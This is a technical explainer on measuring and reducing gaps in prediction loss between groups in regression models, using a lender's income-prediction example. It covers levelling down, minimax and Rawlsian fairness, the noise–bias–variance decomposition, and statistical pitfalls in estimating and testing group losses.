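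The drawback of the guarantee is that the choice of regressor depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline predicted 56 for everyone instead of 50, its losses would be 296 and 476. The smaller relative improvement would then be 75% for B and 81% for C, so the lender would switch to C although no regressor had changed. If the lender instead used absolute improvement over the original baseline, it would pick A, because group 1 can gain at most 50 and only A gives it the full 50. Han and colleagues accept that no rule is best everywhere, and they advise deciding which properties matter in a given setting before choosing the rule.

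### Levelling down

Of these rules, only equal losses leads the lender to a regressor that is worse than the baseline for both groups. The constant 65 is an example of a uniform regressor, a model that predicts about equally badly for everyone. A uniform regressor is easy to build when labels are 0 and 1, because predicting 0.5 gives every person a squared loss of 0.25. No constant gives everyone the same loss on incomes, since people earn different amounts. But for any two groups whose mean incomes differ, there is one constant that gives both groups the same average loss.

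The philosopher Derek Parfit named the general problem the Levelling Down Objection. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, aims it at the view that inequality is bad in itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it makes things better in at least one way, however it disappears.
2. Inequality can disappear because the better-off lose what they had, while nobody gains.
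3. On this view, such a loss makes things better in one way.
4. A change that harms some people and benefits nobody is not better in any way.
5. Inequality is therefore not bad in itself.

Parfit's most vivid example is blinding the sighted without helping the blind. The lender can do something similar if it may use group membership. It keeps D and adds random noise with a variance of 72 to every prediction in group 1. Group 1's loss rises from 184 to 256 and group 2's stays at 256, so the MUD falls from 72 to zero, which is a perfect result if MUD is the only criterion.

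Most egalitarians would reject premise 4. They value people's welfare as well as equality, so they can say that blinding the sighted is better in one way but much worse overall. Parfit notes that a critic must therefore deny that levelling down is good in any way, not just show that it would be wrong. A lender can take the same position as these egalitarians by combining the MUD with the overall loss, but this avoids levelling down only if the lender gives accuracy enough weight. If the lender wants the most accurate regressor in the table with a MUD of at most 5, its only option is the constant 65.

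The levelling-down objection also needs a link between loss and welfare, because Parfit's premises are about how well off people are. A lower loss does not always leave someone better off. For example, an applicant whose predicted income is too high may be glad of the bigger loan. Levelling down is more clearly harmful when people want the prediction to be right, as patients usually do.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the field has adopted "strict egalitarianism by default", because most fairness measures record only gaps between groups. They imagine a cancer-screening model that misses more cases among Black patients. Its developers first flag more Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also causes some false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by flagging fewer white patients, which helps no Black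 patient and leaves more cancers undetected.

They trace the problem to how developers select models. A requirement of equality doesn't specify the level at which groups should be equal, so developers choose the most accurate model that meets it. As with separate cutoffs, changes to the least certain cases usually reduce accuracy the least, and both groups have such cases. Moving both groups towards the middle therefore reduces accuracy less than raising one to the level of the other. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two fairness toolkits, each constraint narrowed the gap by improving the measured rate for one group and reducing it for the other. A report that gives only the gap would omit this reduction.

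Such a reduction is levelling down in their sense only if it brings no improvement for the other group. When several groups share one model, lowering the loss in one group can require raising it in another. In the move from D to E, group 1 loses 14 points and group 2 gains 6. A lender might think this a poor exchange, but it is not levelling down, because group 2 benefits.

Their remedy is to set a minimum rate for every group, such as the share of cancers that the model must find, instead of requiring equal rates. Bounded group loss is the equivalent for regression. Adding noise to group 1's predictions cannot bring group 2's loss below the limit, so the lender has no reason to add it. Agarwal and colleagues likewise say that their condition does not force the model to perform artificially worse on every group to match the one that is hardest to predict.

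Parfit describes a similar position in ethics. Some egalitarians believe the worse-off have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. They can avoid the objection entirely, because they do not regard inequality as bad in itself.

Minimax is a weaker reply. It does not reward levelling down, but it does not rule it out on its own. The lender could add noise to F's predictions for group 1 until that group's loss rose from 230 to 240, and the highest loss would still be 240. To prevent this, the lender can choose, among regressors with the same highest loss, the one with the lowest loss in the next-worst group or the lowest overall loss.

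Training can also fail to reach the minimax solution. On the law school data with labels of 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues report that ordinary training gave an overall loss of 0.129 and a worst group loss of 0.198. DRO, which is meant to protect the worst-off group, gave 0.249 and 0.250, almost exactly the losses of a uniform regressor. It reduced the MUD from 0.073 to 0.001 but left even the worst-served group worse off. Applying the minimax rule correctly to these two models would have selected the ordinary one, so the failure comes from the approximation rather than the rule.

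A stricter safeguard is to forbid harm relative to the model that the lender would otherwise use. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) warns of a "race to the bottom" and adds a no-harm condition that uses the model trained without fairness constraints as the reference. If the lender applied such a condition to each group's loss, with D as the reference, it would have to reject every other candidate in the table, since each raises the loss of at least one group. The condition can be met by a fairer model only when the original model is inefficient, so that some other model is at least as good for every group. Wang and colleagues use "harmless" in a weaker sense, since overall loss can stay unchanged when one group loses if another gains enough.

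### Does "Rawlsian" fit?

Wang and colleagues call their aim Rawlsian fairness, after the political philosopher John Rawls. His difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to everyone's advantage. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) explain in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that this means making the least advantaged group as well off as possible in absolute terms. Under this principle, a large gap is acceptable if every way of narrowing it would leave the least advantaged group worse off.

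Researchers use the label "Rawlsian" for two aims. Han and colleagues use it for minimising the highest group loss, as does a reviewer of *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), who writes of "Rawlsian max-min fairness". Wang and colleagues use it for reducing disparity, and their conference slides give the goal as equal utility across groups. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, cite the difference principle but define Rawlsian fairness as minimising the variance of group utilities. They argue that this agrees with Rawls because, once the variance is minimised, any further gain for the worst-off group would benefit the others equally. The table contradicts this, since the constant 65 has zero variance between groups but a worst loss of 575, while F has a small variance and a worst loss of 240.

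According to Hertweck and colleagues, the two aims differ because one can check whether a distribution is equal by looking at it alone, but has to compare it with the feasible alternatives to know whether the worst-off are as well off as possible. They therefore list the variance and the gap between the highest and lowest values as measures for egalitarianism, but not for maximin, the principle of making the lowest value as high as possible. A lender cannot tell from a small MUD whether another regressor would serve the worst-off group better.

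The label fits Wang and colleagues' full method better than their measure of fairness, because the method also limits the overall loss. A uniform regressor exceeds this limit. With two equally large groups, the worse-served group's loss is the overall loss plus half the MUD, which is 220 + 36 = 256 for D and 224 + 26 = 250 for E. At a fixed overall loss, reducing the MUD therefore lowers the worse-served group's loss.

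With three groups, this does not always hold. Suppose one regressor has losses of 100, 200 and 300 in three equally large groups, and another has losses of 50, 275 and 275. Both have an overall loss of 200. The first has the smaller MUD and the smaller variance, but the second has the lower worst loss, so it is better by the maximin standard.

A fairness criterion can take gaps into account and still lead to maximin. *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) defines a "least-difference principle", under which a gap counts against a model only if another model narrows it, harms no group and makes the worst-off group better off. The paper cites a result from social choice theory that, under reasonable assumptions, any solution that satisfies this principle and leaves no possible improvement unmade must maximise the lowest utility. Minimising the gap alone does not guarantee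 this.

Even minimax is Rawlsian only in form, because Rawls was concerned with people's social and economic position, and the group with the highest prediction loss may not be the worst off in that sense. In the lender's example, group 2 has the higher loss under every regressor from A to F, but also the higher average income. If the lender followed the minimax rule and moved from D to F, it would make its predictions worse for the poorer group to improve them slightly for the richer one.

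## Where differences in group loss come from

If a lender's losses are 30 in one group and 100 in another, the lender could record more about each applicant, train a more flexible model or collect more data. Which of these would help depends on why the losses differ. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a group's loss into noise, bias and variance, which have different remedies. They argue that developers should examine these parts before constraining a model to be fair.

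### Noise, bias and variance

The split treats the training data as random. If the lender had drawn a different sample of past applicants, the same algorithm would have produced a different regressor. Let f_D(x) be the prediction after training on dataset D, and let f̄(x) be the average of these predictions over all possible datasets of the same size. Let f\*(x) be the Bayes prediction, which here is the mean income of people in the applicant's group with file x. For any applicant,

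Y − f_D(x) = [Y − f\*(x)] + [f\*(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f_D(x)].

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross products. The cross products average to zero, because Y is f\*(x) on average, f_D(x) is f̄(x) on average, and a new applicant's income is independent of the training data. The expected squared loss at x is therefore

E[(Y − f\*(x))²] + (f\*(x) − f̄(x))² + E[(f_D(x) − f̄(x))²],

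which is noise plus (squared) bias plus variance. For example, suppose people with a certain file earn 50 on average, with a variance of 100. If the lender's algorithm predicts 47 on average, with a standard deviation of 4 between training sets, the expected loss is 100 + 9 + 16 = 125. Averaging over a group's members gives the group loss, so the gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

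The noise is the group's noise floor, which only better features can lower. Bias comes from a model that is too simple. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relation may be accurate where most of group 1 lies but not where most of group 2 lies. A more complex model reduces bias but tends to have more variance, which is the part that more data reduces.

Chen and colleagues define the Bayes prediction separately for each group, so if a model may not use group, any difference between the groups' mean incomes for the same file counts as bias that a richer model can't remove. In the earlier example with a noisy signal of income, this bias accounts for the 16 points by which the Bayes regressor without group did worse than the one with group.

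Variance and noise have simpler effects in regression than in binary decisions. Under squared loss, variance always adds to a group's loss. When accuracy is the measure, variance can reduce a group's errors, because if most training sets lead to the wrong decision, a change of training set can only help. Noise that is the same for every file cancels out of the gap between groups under squared loss, but it need not cancel when the measure is accuracy.

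### A gap that better training cannot close

Suppose the lender somehow knows the noise floors of its two groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| Noise floor | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| Removable with the present features | 5 | 0 | |

Better training could reduce group 1's loss by only 5 and group 2's not at all, which would widen the gap from 70 to 75. With the present features, the lender can make the losses equal only by raising group 1's loss to 100, which is called levelling down.

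Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, if two groups have different noise floors, no model can give them equal expected losses unless it uses extra information or has more bias or variance than the Bayes regressor. For the losses to be equal, an opposite difference in bias and variance must offset the difference in noise, and the Bayes regressor has no bias or variance. Most fairness methods work by adding such an offset. Chen and colleagues consider this justified only if the model is already close to the Bayes regressor and nobody can measure more variables.

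The second condition matters because a noise floor depends on the features as well as the people. Suppose that, among members of group 2 with identical files, half have a second job and earn 16 more on average than the others. The average incomes of the two halves are then 8 above and 8 below the overall average, which accounts for 64 of the variance of 100. If the lender asked about second jobs, the floor would fall to 36. The group losses could then be 30 and 36, and nobody would be worse off. A large gap can therefore be a good reason for the lender to change what it records, even if it doesn't justify training the model differently.

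### Estimating the parts

A lender can estimate variance by retraining its model on resampled data. Separating noise from bias is much harder, because nobody knows the Bayes regressor. Chen and colleagues note that without further assumptions about the data, no estimate of the noise has a guaranteed rate of convergence. Comparing two models is easier because the noise is the same for both, so the lender can estimate how they differ in bias without knowing the noise.

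Another approach is to train on larger and larger samples and fit a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ to each group's loss, where n is the sample size. The constant δ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, so it contains the noise and any bias that more data would not remove. Chen and colleagues tried this on synthetic data with known noise and found δ difficult to estimate accurately.

*FairTree* (2026), an auditing method, uses "bias" and "variance" differently, to mean the average and the spread of a single trained model's errors, which it compares between groups. This needs only one test set and shows whether the model systematically predicts too low for one group. However, a large spread could come from noise, a model that is too simple or too little data, so the lender can't tell from it which remedy to choose.

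The 2018 experiments used all of these ideas, mostly on yes-or-no outcomes. On the Adult data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. The estimated unavoidable error rate due to noise was 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. In a test on 25,879 intensive-care patients, the error rate in predicting deaths among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. More training data seemed unlikely to help there, so Chen and colleagues recommended adding features such as laboratory results.

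Chen and colleagues' one regression task was to predict the ratings in 13,244 book reviews from the text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the MSE was 0.358 for these and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted curves put the loss with unlimited data at about 0.001 for both groups. This would mean that noise contributed almost nothing to the gap, but also that the text determines the rating almost perfectly, which is hard to believe. Their direct test is more convincing. They held the number of reviews of men's books fixed and added reviews of women's books until the numbers were equal. The loss for women's books fell far below the loss for men's, so more data clearly helped the smaller group but did not make the losses equal.

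### Equal measurement error, unequal losses

*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that losses can differ between groups even when the lender's information is equally accurate for everyone. The paper assumes that a true feature z determines the outcome exactly, y = βz + α, with the same β and α in both groups. The lender observes only x = z + u, where the measurement error u has mean zero, has the same distribution for everyone, and is independent of z and the group. The paper also assumes unlimited training data.

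A least-squares regression on x has a slope of (1 − Λ)β instead of β, where

Λ = Var(u) / (Var(z) + Var(u))

is the share of the variation in x that is measurement error. People with a high x tend to have a positive error, so the regression moves their predictions back towards the average. If μ is the overall mean of z and μ_a is its mean in group a, the loss in group a is

(Λβ)²[Var_a(z) + (μ_a − μ)²] + (1 − Λ)²β²Var(u).

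The last term is the same for both groups. The rest is larger for a group whose members vary more or whose mean is further from the overall mean. In the following examples, z is income, the lender sees a noisy record of it, and Λ is one half.

| | Different spreads (group 1 / group 2) | Different means and sizes (group 1 / group 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 50% / 50% | 80% / 20% |
| Mean income | 50 / 50 | 40 / 60 |
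| Variance of income | 100 / 300 | 100 / 100 |
| Variance of measurement error | 200 / 200 | 164 / 164 |
| Group loss | 75 / 125 | 70 / 130 |
| Income minus prediction, on average | 0 / 0 | −2 / 8 |

When the groups' incomes have different spreads, fitting a separate model to each group would not close the gap. If incomes and errors are normally distributed, the best regressor for each group has a loss of about 67 in group 1 and 120 in group 2. Most of the gap is therefore what Chen and colleagues call noise, even though the records are equally accurate for both groups. Group 1's incomes are close together, so the group's mean is a fairly good guess for any member, and errors in the records matter less.

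When the groups differ in mean and size, the shared line fits the large group better and underpredicts the small group's income by 8,000 dollars on average. Adding group membership as a feature corrects this and lowers both groups' losses to about 62. But two people with the same true income would then get predictions about 12,000 dollars apart if they belonged to different groups, which violates separation. Khani and Liang also show that if the groups' mean incomes later become equal, a model that uses group membership keeps treating the groups differently until new training data outweigh the old.

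Khani and Liang tested the theory by adding artificial noise to the features in three real datasets. On the crime data, where communities of different racial makeup differ in both means and variances, more noise widened the gap in squared error. For law students grouped by race, 86% of whom were white, noise widened the gap only when the model could not use race. It did not widen the gap between male and female law students, whose features and grades had similar distributions. These results fit the formula well, even though real data do not satisfy its assumptions. They suggest measuring the same feature more than once, which lets a developer estimate the measurement error and correct for it.

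### Bounding the gap and training against it

Collecting better data can be slow, expensive or impossible. In *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021) therefore look for a way to reduce the gap using the data developers already have.

Chi and colleagues begin with a condition that ensures equal losses are possible. The loss of a constant prediction depends only on the mean and variance of a group's outcomes, so if the groups share both, every constant gives them equal losses. If they share only the mean, as in the example with different spreads, no constant does. The condition rarely holds in practice, as Chi and colleagues note, and it guarantees equal losses only for a constant prediction, which is useless as a model.

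Their next theorem extends the lower bound that Zhao proved for regressors satisfying demographic parity. The two group losses must sum to at least ½(W₁(outcomes) − W₁(predictions))², where W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups. If the predictions are further apart than the outcomes, the bound is zero. If the lender's groups have incomes 20 apart but predictions only 10 apart, the losses must sum to at least 50. The bound doesn't determine how the total loss divides between the groups.

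The main theorem concerns the gap itself. If all outcomes and predictions lie between −M and M, the theorem gives

gap ≤ 8M² · TV + 3M · D.

TV is the total variation distance between the groups' outcome distributions. D is the difference between the groups' mean predictions at the same outcome, averaged over whichever group's outcomes give the smaller result. The theorem suggests that losses can differ between groups because their outcomes differ or because people with the same outcome get different predictions.

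The bound is loose. It is uninformative once TV reaches one half, because no squared loss can exceed 4M². The TV between two normal income distributions with means of 40 and 60 and standard deviations of 10 is 0.68.

It also omits the spread of the predictions, so it can fail. Suppose incomes have the same distribution in both groups. A regressor predicts 50 for everyone in group 1, and either 40 or 60 in group 2, depending on a feature unrelated to income. The mean prediction is 50 at every income in both groups, so TV and D are both zero and the theorem implies equal losses, but group 2's loss is higher by 100. The proof replaces the difference in average squared predictions with the difference in average predictions, which is not valid in general. A correct version would have to compare the squared predictions as well.

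In the noisy-signal example, the groups' mean incomes differed, but the Bayes regressor that used group membership had equal losses across groups. This contradicts Chi and colleagues' conclusion that losses must be unequal when outcome distributions differ, which an upper bound can't establish.

Their training method is sounder than the bound because it is designed to match whole distributions. A neural network turns each person's features into a representation and predicts the outcome from it. An adversary is trained to predict the person's group from the representation and the true outcome. The network minimises its squared loss minus λ times the adversary's loss, so a larger λ puts more weight on making the group hard to predict. Because the adversary is given the outcome, the method doesn't have to compare people with exactly the same income. It needs to know people's groups only during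 training.

If the adversary cannot predict group membership any better from the representation and the outcome together than from the outcome alone, the predictions satisfy separation. People with the same income then have the same expected loss in both groups, but even with perfect training the group losses can still differ if one group has more people at incomes that are hard to predict. In the example with different spreads, the regression satisfies separation exactly, yet the group losses are 75 and 125.

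One version of the method, CENet, uses an ordinary classifier as the adversary, while the other, WassersteinNet, penalises the Wasserstein distance between the groups' joint distributions of representation and outcome. Chi and colleagues state that minimising this distance also produces separation, but this need not hold when outcomes differ between the groups. Suppose incomes have the same shape in both groups but means of 40 and 60, and the representation records how far each person's income is from their own group's mean. The distance is then 20, the lowest possible value, but separation fails because two people with the same income have different representations if they belong to different groups.

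The experiments compared both versions with bounded group loss and with a method that limits how much of the variation in predictions group membership can explain. They used five datasets and averaged results over ten runs. The new methods had the best trade-offs between R² and the gap on four datasets. On the fifth, the law school data, they reduced the gap only by greatly reducing accuracy. WassersteinNet was more reliable than CENet, whose training was unstable and which sometimes failed to reduce the gap on three datasets. Bounded group loss also narrowed gaps somewhat, although it isn't designed to. On the crime data, tightening its limit reduced the gap from 0.024 to 0.019, but R² fell from 0.54 to 0.39.

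This is weaker evidence for regression than five datasets would normally provide. Two of them, Adult and COMPAS, have yes-or-no outcomes. The insurance data are simulated, and Chi and colleagues reduced them to 33 men and 331 women to create an imbalance, which leaves about ten men in each test set. Only the crime and law school datasets contain real data with continuous outcomes, and the method worked well on just one of them. The printed results for the method that limits the influence of group are also almost identical on these two datasets, which looks like a copying error.

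### Limited data and a shared model

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies how limited data affects two groups that share one linear model, for example because the law discourages separate ones. The true coefficients can differ between the groups. The lender chooses a weight λ and minimises λ times group 1's loss plus (1 − λ) times group 2's. If each group's own best model has a loss on that group no higher than its loss on the other, varying λ traces out the fairness-accuracy frontier, which is the set of models where neither group's loss nor the gap between them can be reduced without increasing another of the three.

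Suppose the lender uses only work experience, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in each group. One extra unit raises income by 4 in group 1 and by 8 in group 2, and the noise floors are equal. With equal weights, the best shared coefficient is 6, which puts each group's loss 2² = 4 above its floor. If the lender estimates 6.5 instead because its sample is small, group 1's loss is 2.5² = 6.25 above its floor and group 2's is 1.5² = 2.25 above. The average loss rises by only 0.25, but group 1's loss rises by 2.25 and group 2's falls by 1.75, which creates an unintended gap of 4 between them.

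The weighted loss is at its minimum at the best coefficient, so small errors in estimating the coefficient hardly change the loss. Each group's own loss is usually not at its minimum there, so it changes in proportion to the error. The groups' losses can therefore shift much more than the weighted loss does. Fallah and colleagues prove that, in large samples and under simplifying assumptions about the features, each group has a nearly even chance of gaining from the estimation error, but the two groups cannot both gain.

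If the lender already knows how the features vary within each group, both groups' losses rise on average over all possible samples. The loss rises more for the group whose features vary more, because the same error in a coefficient changes its predictions more. If the features vary equally, the average increase is the same for both groups, even when one group's sample is much smaller. In simulations with 15 features and 30 people from each group, the group with the wider spread of features had the larger increase in loss. With equal spreads and samples of 50 and 30, the increases were about the same. These results depend on the groups sharing all their coefficients. A flexible model that learns partly separate patterns for each group would probably do worse for the group with less data.

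The analysis also shows how to divide a budget for collecting outcomes. If the features are known to vary equally in both groups, the sample sizes should be roughly proportional to each group's weight times the standard deviation of its noise. With equal weights and noise floors of 25 and 100, the standard deviations are 5 and 10, so the lender should collect twice as many outcomes from group 2. This split brings the shared model closer to the one the lender wants, but it cannot lower group 2's noise floor.

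A lender that must also estimate how the features vary makes an additional error, which grows with the squared distance between the groups' coefficients. The best shared coefficient in the example is 6 only because experience varies equally in both groups. A lender that misjudged this would combine 4 and 8 in the wrong proportions, even if it knew both numbers exactly. The bound on this error favours equal sample sizes. In the simulations, the best division of the budget moved from the lender's chosen weights towards an even split as the groups' coefficients grew further apart.

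Limited data also changes which trade-off the lender gets. In the simulations, a model that gave one group a very high weight had losses closest to those of a model with a more even weighting. Fallah and colleagues prove that the error along the whole frontier shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of each group's sample size. A lender with plenty of data on group 1 but little on group 2 therefore cannot reliably compare its trade-offs.

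## Measurement problems of group losses

A lender that knows why its group losses differ can still misread the gap, because which group has the larger loss can depend on how the lender measures errors.

### Money, percentages and variance

Suppose a model predicts a price of 120,000 dollars for a house that sells for 100,000, and 1,050,000 dollars for one that sells for 1,000,000. The second error is larger in dollars (50,000 against 20,000), and its square is more than six times the square of the first. In relative terms, the first error is larger (20% against 5%). If group 1 mostly owns cheap houses and group 2 expensive ones, the model will appear to serve group 2 badly when errors are measured by MSE, and group 1 badly when they are measured as percentages.

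The better measure is the one that reflects the consequences of the error. A bank that lends against the houses loses dollars, but an owner whose tax is proportional to the valuation overpays by 20% or 5%, so studies of property tax use ratios. In *Error Parity Fairness*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) advise auditors to choose an error function that suits the decision, and to repeat the analysis if several are plausible.

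Percentage errors become very large when the true value is close to zero. They are also larger for overpredictions than for underpredictions by the same factor, since predicting double the true value is an error of 100% and predicting half of it is an error of only 50%. The logarithms of the prediction and the outcome differ by 0.69 in both cases, so this difference is often a better measure for prices and incomes above zero.

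Dividing by the variance of the outcomes can also reverse the ranking of the groups. If the lender's loss is 30 in group 1 and 100 in group 2, group 1 seems better served. If incomes have a variance of 100 in group 1 and 400 in group 2, however, R² (one minus the loss divided by the variance) is 0.70 in group 1 and 0.75 in group 2. The ranking reverses because R² compares the model with a constant prediction of the group's own mean, and the loss of that constant is the group's variance, which is four times as large in group 2.

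The error itself is what affects applicants, and it is typically about 5,500 dollars in group 1 and 10,000 in group 2. The loss is therefore a better measure of harm, while R² is a better measure of how much the model has learned about each group. R² doesn't correct for noise floors either, because incomes that vary a lot may be easy or hard to predict. The lender should publish the loss, the variance and R² together.

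Rescaling can hide how large a disagreement is. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes an index that rescales each metric to run from 0 to 1, then averages the differences between metrics over the groups. With two groups, each metric becomes 0 for one group and 1 for the other, so two metrics either agree completely or disagree completely. In the lender's example, loss and R² would disagree completely even if the groups' R² values were 0.700 and 0.701.

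### Too high or too low

If a model overpredicts every income in group 1 by 10 and underpredicts every income in group 2 by 10, both groups have an MSE of 100, although the signed error, f(X) − Y, is +10 in group 1 and −10 in group 2. A group's MSE equals the square of its average signed error plus the variance of its errors. Here the variance is zero, so the whole loss is systematic, and a lender allowed to use group membership could remove it by shifting each group's predictions by 10. If half of each group's errors were +10 and half were −10, each group's MSE would still be 100, but shifting all of its predictions by the same amount would not reduce it.

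When everyone wants a higher prediction, or everyone wants a lower one, the direction of the error determines who is harmed. Gursoy and Kakadiaris give the example of credit card limits, where a group with positive average errors gets higher limits than its true outcomes justify. For insurance premiums, the same errors would put the group at a disadvantage. For drug doses, errors in either direction do harm, so a squared or absolute error makes sense, but Gursoy and Kakadiaris think such cases are rare.

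The average and the median of a group's signed errors can lead to different conclusions. *RISE* (2026), a visual tool for examining classifiers, compares the groups' median errors. Suppose ten applicants have identical files, nine of them earn 40, and one earns 140. The Bayes regressor predicts 50, so nine errors are +10 and one is −90. The average error is zero but the median is +10, so a group with many such files would seem overpredicted if judged by its median.

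### A few large errors

Suppose the model is off by 5 for 99 of the 100 people in group 1 and by 200 for the other, while it is off by 10 for everyone in group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 425 | 100 |
| Mean absolute error | 7 | 10 |
| Median absolute error | 5 | 10 |

Group 1's MSE is four times group 2's, although 99% of group 1's members have errors half as large as anyone's in group 2. One person accounts for 94% of group 1's loss. The lender should check whether that person's income was mistyped. If it's correct, deleting the case would hide the applicant whom the model serves worst. It is better to keep the case and report the median error and the share of the loss from the largest 1% of errors.

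### Small groups and many groups

A measured group loss also contains sampling noise. If errors are normally distributed with a variance of 100, individual squared errors have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 141, and the loss of a group of n people has a standard error of 141/√n. The groups that determine the MUD tend to be those whose losses noise has pushed furthest up or down. In the following example, 2,000 applicants are split evenly into groups and the true loss is 100 in every group, so the true MUD is always zero.

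| Number of groups | People in each | Standard error of each loss | Average measured MUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 400 | 7.1 | 16 |
| 10 | 200 | 10 | 31 |
| 20 | 100 | 14 | 53 |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this pattern in a simulation that divided 5,000 people among 5 to 150 groups. All six summaries of disparity they tried, including the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest values, were too high on average. A lender that compared its MUD by sex with its MUD by race and age combined could therefore conclude that the disparity by race and age was worse, even if neither disparity existed.

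The measured variance of the group losses exceeds the true variance, on average, by the mean of the groups' squared standard errors. With ten groups of 200 people, a true variance of 0 and standard errors of 10, the measured variance averages 0 + 10² = 100, so subtracting the noise term gives the correct value of 0. Lum and colleagues recommend this correction, with negative results set to zero. For a regressor, each squared standard error can be estimated as the variance of the individual losses in the group divided by the group's size. This estimate is unreliable when a few large errors dominate the group's loss.

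An interval around such a number is usually computed with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data and repeats the calculation. Each draw adds about as much noise as the original sample contained, so the correction has to subtract roughly twice as much. Lum and colleagues tested this with 100 groups whose true performance was identical. The 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero more than 99% of the time with the double correction, but never with the single correction or none. On the Adult data, uncorrected intervals suggested a clear difference in true positive rates across ages and races, but the corrected intervals included zero. These tests used classification rates, but the same reasoning applies to any average, including a group loss.

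Another response is to leave out small groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that a check on group size reduced one classifier's measured gap on census data from 0.302 to 0.078, so tiny groups had probably produced most of the gap. But Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups can further marginalise the people in them. It is more honest to keep these groups and report a wide interval, which pooling several years of data can narrow.

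### Testing whether errors differ

Gursoy and Kakadiaris propose a test in two steps. They define error parity as the same distribution of errors in every group, which is stricter than equal losses. The groups with errors of +10 and −10 have equal losses but fail error parity. (Hu and colleagues use the same name for similar average errors.)

The first step is an Anderson-Darling test, which compares whole distributions and is more sensitive to their tails than a test based on the KS gap. If the result is not significant, Gursoy and Kakadiaris call the system fair. If it is significant, the second step compares each pair of groups on the mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the errors are) and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). It shuffles the group labels thousands of times and counts how often this produces a difference as large as the real one.

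They applied the test to forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases in US counties in 2021, using percentage errors because county populations differ so much. They compared counties where the non-Hispanic white share of the population was above the national figure with all the others. All five forecasting models failed the first step. The combined model's errors averaged −10% in the whiter counties and −6% in the others, and varied slightly more in the others. It is unclear which group was worse off, since a forecast that is too low may bring a county fewer medical resources but also lighter restrictions. One model's errors had a kurtosis of 940 in one set of counties and 1,550 in the other, and even this difference was not significant.

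The test needs a representative sample and reliable, unbiased outcomes, as Gursoy and Kakadiaris acknowledge. It also assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for the COVID-19 data because they contain many weekly forecasts for the same counties. A model that forecasts too low for a county one week is likely to do so again the next, so the at least 44,000 forecasts per model provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

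A non-significant result is weak evidence of fairness when groups are small. Gursoy and Kakadiaris point out that ten people are enough to reach the 1% level, and conclude that the method works well with small samples. But there are 252 ways to divide ten errors into two groups of five, and only the two most extreme give a p-value below 1% (2/252, or 0.8%). The lender would detect a difference in average error at this level only if every error in one group was larger than every error in the other.

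*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) had already described a subtler problem with the second step. Shuffling labels gives exact results only if the two distributions are identical, but the second step runs only after the first has rejected that hypothesis.

Suppose two groups have the same true average loss. Group 1 has 900 people, and their individual losses have a standard deviation of 50. Group 2 has 100 people, with a standard deviation of 200. The true standard error of the gap in average loss is about 20. Shuffling the group labels spreads group 2's extreme losses over both groups and gives a standard error of 8.3. A test at the 5% level would then give a false positive about 42% of the time.

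Dividing the gap by its estimated standard error, both in the real data and after each shuffle, corrects this problem. In a simulation by DiCiccio and colleagues where two groups had equal false negative rates, plain shuffling raised a false alarm in 12% of cases and the corrected version in 4.9%. In another, with continuous errors and no correlation with the protected attribute, an existing auditing tool reported a correlation 75% of the time and the corrected test 4% of the time. The same algorithm works for regression. In the COVID-19 data, the smaller set of counties also had the more variable errors, the combination that causes false alarms. The differences in average error are large enough to remain significant after this correction, but perhaps not after accounting for the dependence between weeks.

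Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. Five groups form ten pairs, so four statistics for each pair make 40 tests. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 1% level would be 33%. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests keeps this chance at or below 1%.

In very large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant. With 100,000 people in each group, losses of 100 and 103 would differ significantly, but the typical errors would be 10,000 and 10,150 dollars. A confidence interval for the gap is therefore more useful to a lender than a p-value.

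### Errors in the range that matters

Two groups can have the same loss but different errors where accuracy matters most. *Intersectional Divergence* (Germino, Moniz and Chawla, 2025) proposes a measure that accounts for this and compares groups defined by combinations of attributes, such as Black women, instead of by one attribute at a time.

They use a model that predicts incomes in a US survey to show why combinations matter. Its mean absolute error was 27% higher for people who were neither Black nor Hispanic than for people who were. Among men the difference was 49%, and among women it was −3%. For a model that predicts COMPAS risk scores, the difference by race was 1% overall but 14% among women. These figures have no confidence intervals, and the income test set had only about 470 people across four groups, so some of the variation may be noise.

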